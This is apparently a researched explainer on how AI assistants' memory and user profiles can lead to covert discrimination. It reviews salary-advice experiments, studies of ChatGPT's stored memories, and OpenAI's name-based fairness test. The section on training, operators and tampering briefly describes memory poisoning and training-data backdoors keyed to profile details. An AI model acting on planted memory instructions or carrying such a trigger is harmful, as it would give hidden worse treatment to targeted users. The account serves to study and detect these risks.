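# Covert discrimination through AI assistants' memory and user profiles

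## How an assistant learns who is asking, and when that becomes discrimination

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Early versions began every conversation with no information about the user. Companies have since added memory, meaning information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. They use memory for personalization, which means adapting answers to what the system knows or infers about the user.

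Personalization makes an assistant's behaviour identity-conditional, meaning that its answer to the same request changes with who the user is or seems to be. Many of these changes are harmless or welcome. They become covert discrimination when a group of users gets worse treatment that nobody discloses and that an affected user cannot see from their own conversation. This is a failure of first-person fairness, which concerns the person using the assistant rather than the people it helps to judge, such as job applicants.

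### From a stored profile to an answer

A user who asks what salary to request in a new job may type only one sentence, but the model receives much more text. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) described how developers add to a user's message behind the scenes. The operator, the company or person that deploys the model in a product, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. The product may then add notes from earlier conversations and profile fields, which are stored entries such as the user's name, job, location or custom instructions. Some services also ask the user to fill out an intake form before the chat begins and pass the answers to the model.

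ChatGPT can draw information about a user from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It may also use the name on the account. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) reported that ChatGPT adds a running profile of the user to each new conversation, and that his own had almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 16 sections.

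The model treats all of this as one text to continue. Write *s* for the system prompt, *m* for everything the product has added about the user, *q* for the question, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer. The model produces one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is

P(*y* | *s*, *m*, *q*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*, *m*, *q*) × P(*y*₂ | *s*, *m*, *q*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *s*, *m*, *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

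Every part of an assistant's answer depends on the memory it receives about the user. A product may filter what goes into that memory, but once a fact is there, no separate step excludes it as irrelevant to a question about salary. A note that the user has two young children can help the assistant answer a question about bedtimes, but it can also lower a pay recommendation if the training text linked parenthood with lower pay.

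A small experiment shows that stored opinions can carry over in this way. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used either memory or custom instructions to give ChatGPT accounts four political statements each, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The accounts with Republican-leaning statements got more answers about "economy" and "local", while those with Democratic-leaning statements got more about "democracy" and "global". The study used three accounts and a qualitative reading of the answers, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of its size.

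### Identity that no field states

A user who leaves every profile field blank can still give an assistant clues about who they are. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), phrasing, syntax, choice of topics and cultural framing all carry demographic identity in chat logs, so deleting names does not remove it. Keeping a trait out of storage has a limited effect for the same reason. Since August 2026, Claude's memory has excluded topics such as health and beliefs unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), but the model still receives the user's wording.

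Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested cues of this kind on five small open models. With the help of GPT-4o, they wrote pairs of five-turn conversations that ended with the same request for five films. One version contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or youth slang, and the other had neutral filler. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted them in none. The researchers also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, between the two versions. In some cases, larger differences in activations went with larger changes in the recommendations. The correlations were as high as 0.87, but some were close to zero.

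Film lists are low-stakes, and every user turn in those conversations carried a cue. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used 8,011 real conversations between volunteers and chatbots. They placed each conversation before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salary, and compared the answers by the volunteers' self-reported identity. Llama 3 and Qwen3 both changed their answers, and for some groups in some subject areas they did so on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White than to White users, and higher salaries to women than to men.

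Those percentages count statistically significant differences, which can be tiny when the sample is large. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) reran much of the experiment on three other models and measured the size of the differences. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Between single conversations, the recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job hunting or travel, predicted the answer best. Models were also not good at working out who was speaking. When the researchers asked the much larger Kimi K2.6 to guess seven traits from a conversation, it did better than always naming the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

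A model can treat groups differently without identifying anyone's group. Conversation topics partly serve as a proxy, meaning a detail that predicts a protected trait without being one. The evidence suggests that after a single ordinary conversation, salary advice differs little between groups on average but widely and erratically between individuals. These experiments did not test profiles built from years of chats, which hold far more information than one conversation.

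Whether an assistant treats groups differently also depends on how it learns the user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, over 24 combinations of task and trait. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations, a real conversation history in 9, and a name in the system prompt in 1. Finding no significant difference with one cue is therefore weak evidence that there would be none with another.

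### The matched-pair test

The standard way to detect such differences is the matched-pair test. An examiner sends the same request twice, changing only the identity cue, and compares the answers. The examiner repeats this many times because a model's wording is usually somewhat random, so even identical requests can get different replies.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, applied the method to salary negotiation. In their main experiment, they described job candidates with identical qualifications, experience and occupation, and changed only the first name and pronouns. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The models also ranked 25 negotiable terms, placing remote work and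 parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the prompts didn't mention children or preferences.

These gaps are larger than the ones Neplenbroek and colleagues found, and they run in the opposite direction from the gender gap in Kearney and colleagues' results. The experiments used different models and different cues. One used a name with pronouns, and the others used a stretch of real conversation. Any figure for the gender gap in AI salary advice therefore applies only to the model and cue tested.

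A woman who received one of these answers would have seen a plausible number and a list of things to negotiate, each reasonable on its own. Born and colleagues point out that employers have the data to compare what they offer men and women. A candidate, however, never sees the advice that an otherwise identical man received.

Even a user who suspected a problem would struggle to confirm it. Across the four models, the salary gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, so the answers for men and women overlapped heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random figure from the men's set would exceed one from the women's set about 54 times in 100 at the smallest gap and 65 times at the largest. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 50 answers to each version for the largest gap and about 800 for the smallest. A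 user can ask the same question in ChatGPT's temporary chat, which leaves out memories and custom instructions. But this removes the whole profile at once, so if the answer changes, the cause might be the user's sex, their job title, their last holiday or chance.

Changing the first name in a matched-pair test may change more than gender, because a name can also suggest class, age or ethnicity. Born and colleagues used several names per gender to reduce this problem but acknowledge that it remains. They also measured only the advice, not what people did with it. The test detects differences of every kind, including ones that should be there.

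### Useful, declared and undisclosed differences

Some details about a user change the correct answer. The right dose of many medicines depends on the patient's age, so an assistant that ignored age would be dangerous. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness with nausea, which may not be an emergency for most men but in many women is a symptom of a heart attack. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of its memory system, describes an underwater photographer who asks what flash equipment to buy. With memory, ChatGPT recommends parts that fit the person's camera instead of giving a generic checklist. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check their medical questions to exclude cases where such details matter, so that a difference between groups in their results could not be medically justified.

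Some differences in treatment restrict the user but are public. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). ChatGPT now automatically places users in a separate version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version limits sexual, violent and other sensitive content, and can steer a student who wants a quick homework answer toward working through the steps.

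ChatGPT's age prediction is identity-conditional behaviour based partly on inference. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. OpenAI admits that the predictions are imperfect, and adults the system misjudges get a restricted service. But when a new prediction moves an account out of the adult version, the user receives an email and a prompt in the app. The settings show the age category, and an adult can have it corrected with a selfie or an identity document. Having to hand these over is a real burden, but unlike the women in the salary experiment's position, the person knows what happened and has a way to contest it.

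US civil-rights law has two terms for sorting the remaining cases. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or religion, as when an adviser quotes a client a lower salary because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. If an adviser quotes a lower salary to every client who has ever mentioned part-time work, the rule is neutral but will mostly burden women, so the adviser needs a good reason for it.

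A language model has no written rule to examine, so the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact has to rest on what changes the model's answer. Born and colleagues changed only names and pronouns, so their result resembles disparate treatment. The topic effects that Neplenbroek and colleagues found look more like disparate impact, though the gaps between groups were small. Whether a particular law applies to a chatbot's advice is a separate question.

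Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They are answering the defence that the salary advice reflects a real difference, because women may, on average, value flexible work more. They add that these preferences are partly a product of the working conditions in question, and cite research in which the gender difference shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. Their argument is strongest for salary, since it is hard to see how a preference for flexible hours would justify advising an equally qualified woman to open negotiations with a lower figure.

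### Training, operators and tampering

A difference in treatment can have several sources, and the matched-pair test alone does not show which. Born and colleagues note that the gap they found could come from the original training text, later tuning on human feedback, system prompts or the way the model samples its words. The source matters because it determines who could have known about the difference and where an investigator should look.

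Training can produce a difference in treatment that nobody intended, and the developer may not know about it until someone runs a test. A developer could also train in a difference deliberately, in which case some of its staff would know. Either way, the model contains no written instruction that states the difference. Evidence of it can be found in statistical patterns in the model's answers, internal signals of the kind Yan and colleagues measured, and the developer's records of its training data and earlier model versions, which outsiders rarely see.

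Operators leave better evidence because they work in plain text. If a company instructs its assistant to discourage certain customers, or passes an irrelevant form reply to the model, the choice is recorded in a system prompt, a product configuration and usually logs, which staff can read but customers cannot. The model's developer sets some limits on operators. In explaining its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI distinguished hard rules that no operator or user can override from defaults that they can change. Even published system prompts can be incomplete. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its consumer apps, but Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the model, when questioned, listed further blocks of instructions, including notes on the memory system, that do not appear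 on the public page. An examiner with access to both can compare the operator's product with the same model running without the operator's instructions. A gap in treatment that appears only in the product suggests that the operator is responsible.

Tampering means someone with no authority over the assistant has altered it. In memory poisoning, an outsider plants false facts or instructions in the assistant's memory, and the model then receives them as part of the user's profile. At first only the attacker knows, though a user who checks their saved memories may see the planted text. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can also list sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The memory page in ChatGPT's settings is also incomplete. Khemani describes it as a model-written summary of a profile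 that is itself a model-written summary of the user's chats, so a planted line could affect answers without appearing there.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. If the trigger is a detail in some users' profiles, only those users get the altered answers, and a matched-pair test that does not include that detail will not detect the change.

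## What ChatGPT's memory stores about its users

Memory can lead an assistant to treat users differently only if it holds something about who they are. Normally only the company and the user can see what an assistant has stored, so researchers have asked users to donate copies of their data. Two studies have examined ChatGPT's memory this way, one with 2,050 stored entries and the other with 12,112.

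### Memories from 80 users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Participants requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and passed it on to the researchers. All came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. There were 58 men and 21 women, two-thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States.

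ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call leaves a line in the user's data. The researchers searched for these lines and traced each one to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants. In conversations where ChatGPT saved any memories, it did so after about 9% of the user's messages.

To see who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found one in 84 messages, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without being asked. The search may have missed some requests, because the phrases they list are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

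The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. The law defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and gives extra protection to special categories such as health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of the entries and special-category data in 7%. But 91% of participants had at least one entry containing personal data, and 54% had at least one containing special-category data. Health was the most common special category, with entries for 35% of participants.

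These labels are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The 7% figure is especially uncertain, because a few wrong labels among the many ordinary entries would change such a small share considerably.

GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, meaning they described a mental state such as an emotion, a belief or a desire. Its agreement with the researchers on this label was 93%. One entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. However, 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. A note that someone likes short answers could count, so the 52% is a poor measure of how much intimate information ChatGPT stores.

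The finding that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's full history, including earlier memories. A long history will contain most common words whether or not it supports the memory. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well the full history supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories were rated low because they came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not have. In other cases ChatGPT had guessed, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and it stored "User likes Nirvana." In the same way, ChatGPT could record that a user has diabetes after a question about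 a relative's diabetes.

### A larger sample from more countries

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* similarly analysed data from about 1,200 donors, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Of these donors, 766 had at least one memory, and together they had 12,112 memories. GPT-5 labelled each memory for personal data, health details, information about other people and several other kinds of content.

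About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Names appeared in 14.6%, occupations and employers in 5.8%, locations in 4.2%, and family details such as marital status or children in 3.7%. Eighty-four memories, from 46 users, recorded matters such as addiction, immigration status, domestic violence or a mental-health crisis. Twenty-three memories contained medical details, some with full lists of drugs and doses.

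In both studies, users rarely asked ChatGPT to remember something. Garimella found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6% of entries. The figures for sensitive content are harder to compare. The 7% that Dash and colleagues reported covers any mention of health, religion or another special category, while the 84 memories, 0.7% of Garimella's total, cover only a short list of serious matters. Garimella also labelled special-category data but published no total for it.

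Dash and colleagues provide the better evidence on how memories come about, because they linked each entry to the conversation that produced it and checked some of the labels by hand. Their sample is too small to show how common anything is among ChatGPT's users. The participants were regular users willing to donate their histories, and even a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points either way on the 35% figure for health.

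Garimella's sample is almost ten times as large and covers more countries, so it is more useful for finding rare entries such as immigration status. It also consists of volunteers, and its labels were checked less. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours with AI coding tools, and warns that the results "may not be fully correct".

### How ChatGPT's memory changed in 2026

Both studies counted saved memories, the oldest part of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024 as a list of short notes that ChatGPT writes during a conversation. OpenAI says the system "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. But only a small share of the memories in either study came from explicit requests, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

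In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past chats and can use details not on the list. A new version became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the rollout began on 4 June with paying users in the United States, and free users and other countries were to follow. ChatGPT now updates its memories automatically and selects the details it treats as most important. Users can switch back to the older list.

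The two studies' percentages therefore apply to a system that OpenAI is replacing. They also leave out anything dreaming had built from past chats since 2025.

ChatGPT has also gained other sources of information about its users. Since May, it has been able to use some paying users' stored files and connected Gmail accounts. In July, OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Since 14 September, new health connections have by default let ChatGPT use this information when relevant without asking each time. On 2 October, a feature that connects bank accounts became available to free users in the United States. Connecting these services gives the model far more detail about a user's health and income than a short list of saved notes would.

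On 9 February, OpenAI began testing ads with adult users on its Free and Go plans in the United States. If a user has ad personalization switched on, past chats and memories help determine which ads appear. OpenAI says that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it does not use connected health records to target ads.

Users now see their memory mainly through a summary page, where they can type corrections or delete what the page shows. According to OpenAI's help pages, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, every chat and file that contains it, and any connected app.

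Some users objected when the memory summary replaced the list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the change "really disruptive" because they had used saved memories to configure how ChatGPT worked. The list also helped anyone worried about discrimination, because they could read each entry separately.

Since 27 August, users have been able to choose at the start of a temporary chat whether it uses their memories and custom instructions. The chat adds nothing to memory either way. The choice makes it easier to check what memory does, because a user can ask the same question in both kinds of chat and compare the answers, though a single comparison proves little.

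### Memory in Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory is easier to read in full than ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics during a conversation and lists everything it remembers in the settings, where users can open, edit or delete each topic. Memory is on by default for personal accounts, but a user can pause it, erase it or turn it off for a single chat before sending the first message. As with ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories made from it.

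Claude differs most from ChatGPT in leaving out sensitive topics unless the user opts in. These topics include health, religious beliefs, race, ethnicity, politics and gender identity. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves such information. Claude never saves immigration status or criminal history, even on request.

Anthropic is describing how the system should work, and the ChatGPT research is a reason to test whether it does. When Dash and colleagues did their study, OpenAI also said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked, but they found health information in the memories of about a third of participants. OpenAI's current page instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

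Even if Claude's filter works perfectly, sensitive information can reach the model in other ways. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, and Anthropic doesn't say that these searches exclude health or religion. The user can at least see when a search happens and which chats it used. Claude also remembers "the people and places in your work and life", so a note about a husband or a place of worship could reveal what the filter is supposed to leave out.

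Gemini combines past chats, facts that users enter and information from other Google services. In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was extending the use of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe. The marketing news site PPC Land later reported that the feature would reach the United Kingdom from 29 April, with memory on by default. Users can enter facts in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember them, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

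Users choose separately whether to connect other Google services through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced in January that the feature would link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Users who decline the feature still have the past-chats setting switched on, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

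In March 2026, Google said Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, then available only to paying users in the United States, could draw on "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To include Google Photos, users had to turn on face grouping and identify their own face. To make Gemini forget a fact, they had to delete every chat that contained it and disconnect the app it came from.

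Google also offered a "Try without personalization" option, which produces a new answer without the user's profile. Like ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chat, it excludes the whole profile at once. Users can also ask Gemini whether it used information from past chats, according to 9to5Google, but the model generates the reply, so it is weaker evidence than a log.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

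Users can move their memories from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can paste into their old assistant to request everything it has stored about them, including their name, location, job and family. They then paste the reply into Claude, which turns it into separate memories. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

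Gemini has a similar tool. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* also explains how to upload a complete chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. The upload can include any trait the user has mentioned, even details that the previous assistant left out of its memory. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

Dash and colleagues found that 77% of ChatGPT's saved memories stated or paraphrased what the user had said. The remaining 23% included inferences and unsupported claims, and an import can carry these into a second assistant. Imported memories arrive without the conversations that produced them, so a guess by ChatGPT looks the same as something the user said. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, argues that such a record contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". That overstates the problem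 for ChatGPT's saved memories, since most of them restate what the user said.

### Protected traits in stored memories

Discrimination laws commonly cover race, sex, religion and disability, and some also cover family or immigration status. The two studies show that ChatGPT stores some of these traits directly. The evidence is strongest for health information, which can reveal a disability. Garimella also found entries on marital status, children and immigration status.

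Many other memories contain proxies, such as names, which Dash and colleagues found in the memories of 63% of participants. Garimella found 29 memories that gave a postcode or address, which can indicate ethnicity or income in segregated areas. Information about other people can also reveal something about the user. For example, a woman's profile that names her wife discloses her sexual orientation. More than a quarter of Garimella's users had memories that identified someone else.

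The wording of a memory can also disclose a trait. Dash and colleagues quote an entry about a user's wish to improve "his energy levels", which records the user's sex in a note about diet. Another entry, written in Italian, reveals the user's language as well as their rheumatoid arthritis. Neither study counted such cues, although names and pronouns alone changed the salary advice in Born and colleagues' experiment. Weeber and colleagues' weaker results for names suggest that these cues do not always matter.

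Memories also build up over time. Garimella examined the combined profiles of 577 users with at least three memories each and found that 17 of the profiles contained eight or more demographic attributes. An assistant that receives such a profile could respond to a combination of traits, such as being a migrant and a single parent, and testing one trait at a time would miss this.

### What users cannot inspect

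Most of the saved memories in these studies were available to users in ChatGPT's settings. The newer memory is harder to check. OpenAI says that the summary page may omit details that are less relevant, come from sources it does not display individually, or are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive traits count as unsuitable, the page could omit the details most likely to lead to discrimination.

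A user could therefore correct everything on the summary page and still have an inaccurate or sensitive detail in their profile. Neither study looked for details that an outsider had planted. Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would reword revealing questions before the user sends them but would not remove what an assistant has already stored.

Both studies measured what ChatGPT stores, but neither tested whether a stored trait changes its answers. A diagnosis could stay in memory for years without affecting a reply, since OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context only when doing so is likely to improve the response. Garimella suggests testing this by creating controlled memory profiles, asking the same questions with each, and measuring whether a remembered religion, illness or political concern changes the answers.

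## OpenAI's test of whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether one stored fact, the user's name, changes ChatGPT's answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) attached different names to real ChatGPT requests and compared the answers. As OpenAI researchers, they could use private chats that outsiders cannot see.

This study introduced the term "first-person fairness" for fairness toward a chatbot's own users. Eloundou and colleagues pointed out that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen someone else's. When they mixed real chat requests with the judging tasks common in earlier research on bias, such as deciding on loans, an algorithm that groups texts by similarity separated the two with 99.7% accuracy. Results from the older tests may therefore not carry over to how a chatbot treats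 its own users.

The researchers chose names because a name is probably the most common sign of a user's identity that a chatbot has. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the most common memory was a line stating the user's name.

### How the test works

The researchers used only the first message of each chat, after removing personal information. They discarded messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race, because those details could have contradicted the name being tested. GPT-4o then sorted about a million messages into nine domains, such as employment and health, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. About two-thirds of the messages fit none of these categories, so the results by task exclude them.

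A name could reach the model through ChatGPT's memory or through the custom instructions, where the profile read "My name is" followed by a first name. With custom instructions, the system prompt described the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and instructed the model to acknowledge it only when a request directly concerned it. The two routes gave highly correlated results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was older than the memory feature and received names only through custom instructions, had the highest stereotype rates of the six models tested, so the system prompt evidently did not stop names from affecting its answers.

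For each request, the models answered users with typically female or male names, or with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. GPT-4o then read the request and a pair of answers, without information about which user had received which, and chose one of three options. For gender, the options were that it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, that it would be one to do the reverse, or that neither would be.

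The researchers hid the groups from the grader because an earlier version, when told which group had received each answer, rated almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels. They also replaced any name in the answers with a placeholder. The grader's choice depended partly on which answer came first, so it graded every pair twice, once in each order. The researchers analysed refusals separately because a model that refuses 1% of requests at random will sometimes refuse a woman and not a man, and these chance differences would obscure a stereotype rate of 0.1%.

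For a single request *x*, the score is

*h*(*x*) = P(the pair fits the harmful stereotype) − P(the pair fits its reverse),

and the harmful-stereotype rate *H* is the average of *h*(*x*) over all requests. The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a model answers an ambiguous request in one of two ways, each half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of the pairs will then match the stereotype and a quarter will match its reverse, which gives a score of zero.

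One request from a public collection of chats shows what a high score looks like. A user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. With the name Ashley, it did so only about half of the time. If *p* is the share of education answers that Ashley gets and *q* the share that Anthony gets, and the grader counts every mixed pair as a stereotype, then

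*h* = *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*,

or about 0.45.

### Does the grader agree with people?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers showed about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison to people recruited through Prolific from 48 mainly English-speaking countries. For gender, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86, and the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype 90% of the time. Male and female raters gave similar ratings.

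GPT-4o and the human raters agreed less on race than on gender. The correlation was 0.75 for answers to Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, where they agreed on the direction only 42% of the time. The published rates for gender are therefore much more reliable than those for race.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was also grading OpenAI's models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with models from Anthropic and Meta as graders. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that these models did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for gender, where the best of them did about as well as GPT-4o, but for Hispanic names Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's.

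### The rates by model, task and group

The researchers first had GPT-4o rate the quality of answers to 100,000 random chats on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. They found no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

Harmful stereotypes were rare. OpenAI's own summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), put the rate at around 0.1% overall, and at up to around 1% in some domains for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. These figures are the rate of stereotypes in the expected direction minus the rate of reverse stereotypes, but the subtraction changes them little. For GPT-4o mini, the model the researchers studied most closely, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as those in the expected direction.

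Stereotyping was most common in open-ended writing, with "Write a story" ranking highest. Rap songs, business plans and career advice were also among the more biased tasks. The grader's ratings showed less racial than gender stereotyping in GPT-4o mini's answers, but that ranking is uncertain because the ratings matched people's less closely on race. They also showed more gender stereotyping between typically White male and female names than between typically Asian ones.

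A second analysis looked for any consistent difference, harmful or not. GPT-4o read samples of paired answers, proposed descriptions of how they differed, and checked each description against 100,000 requests. Answers to women used simpler, more general language in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers to men used more technical terms in about the same proportion. In career advice, women more often got a friendly and empathetic tone, while men more often got detail and long-term planning. For debugging code, the proportions were only about one percentage point from 50%.

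No single user could notice a difference this small, which is close in size to the smallest salary gap that Born and colleagues found. The evidence for it is also weaker than the evidence on stereotypes, because GPT-4o's judgments of features such as simple language correlated only weakly with human raters' judgments.

The researchers also tried profiles that stated a trait outright, such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada." They compared the answers with those for a profile that mentioned only Canada. Stating that the user was a woman had by far the largest effect. Religion made little difference except in stories. Hearing and visual impairments mattered mainly in career advice, though a visual impairment also had a large effect on answers to creative prompts. According to the paper's text, stating one's gender had less effect than having a female name, but the axes of the accompanying chart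 show that it had more.

### What post-training changed

OpenAI could also test versions of its models that it never released. After a model's initial training on text, the developer adjusts it in post-training. This includes reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning.

Before its training was finished, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" differently depending on the user's name. It told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and added that she might be reading a Bible verse. It told Anthony that this was a ratio of chromosomes to "crossovers" in genetic algorithms, a programming technique. Both answers were wrong, but the first implied an interest in children and the second an interest in computing. The finished model told both users that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

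After reinforcement learning, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was lower on all 19 tasks, and across them it was roughly a fifth of the earlier rate. It fell most for GPT-4o mini, to about 8% of its earlier level, and least for GPT-4 Turbo, to about 37%.

This is good evidence that the stereotypes came from training, mostly from its early stages, because no operator had asked for them and the researchers had added only the name. It is less clear which part of the later training reduced them. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other measures applied at the same stage may have contributed. Some of the reduction may also come from better answers, since a model that can do the division doesn't need to mention infants.

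### What an average of 0.1% can hide

The average can be low even if names have large effects on a few requests, so it can understate the effect on people who make those requests. The "ece" request had a score of about 0.45. If one request in 450 had that score, and names made no difference to the others, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

OpenAI's headline average also depends on how the researchers weighted the requests. They weighted all tasks within a domain equally, and all domains equally, regardless of how often people use them. The average excludes the two-thirds of messages that fitted no category, though the researchers also rated a random sample of all chats. Because they replayed only first messages, they could not detect a difference that grows over a long conversation.

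The grader looks for recognizable stereotypes, which are only one form of worse treatment, and its instructions are to ignore minor differences. If ChatGPT suggested a salary a few thousand dollars lower for a woman than for a man but otherwise gave the same advice, the grader might well have marked the pair as harmless. Born and colleagues would have found that gap by averaging the figures. OpenAI's low rate is therefore consistent with the salary gaps in later experiments.

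The study covered mainly English-language chats, common American names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. A first name also rarely reveals a disability, immigration status or low income. Eloundou and colleagues add that members of different groups write differently and ask about different things, and that changing the name cannot capture these differences.

Outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because the chats are private, but they can repeat the parts that used two public chat collections, LMSYS and WildChat. OpenAI also published the system prompts so that others can test custom instructions through its API, although this cannot fully reproduce ChatGPT's memory.

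### Later versions of the test

The six models are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but OpenAI still uses a version of the test. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model's release in April, describes more than 600 difficult requests. In each conversation, the user first gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o still grades the responses. GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1, and its result was within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI included the test again in its report on GPT-5.6.

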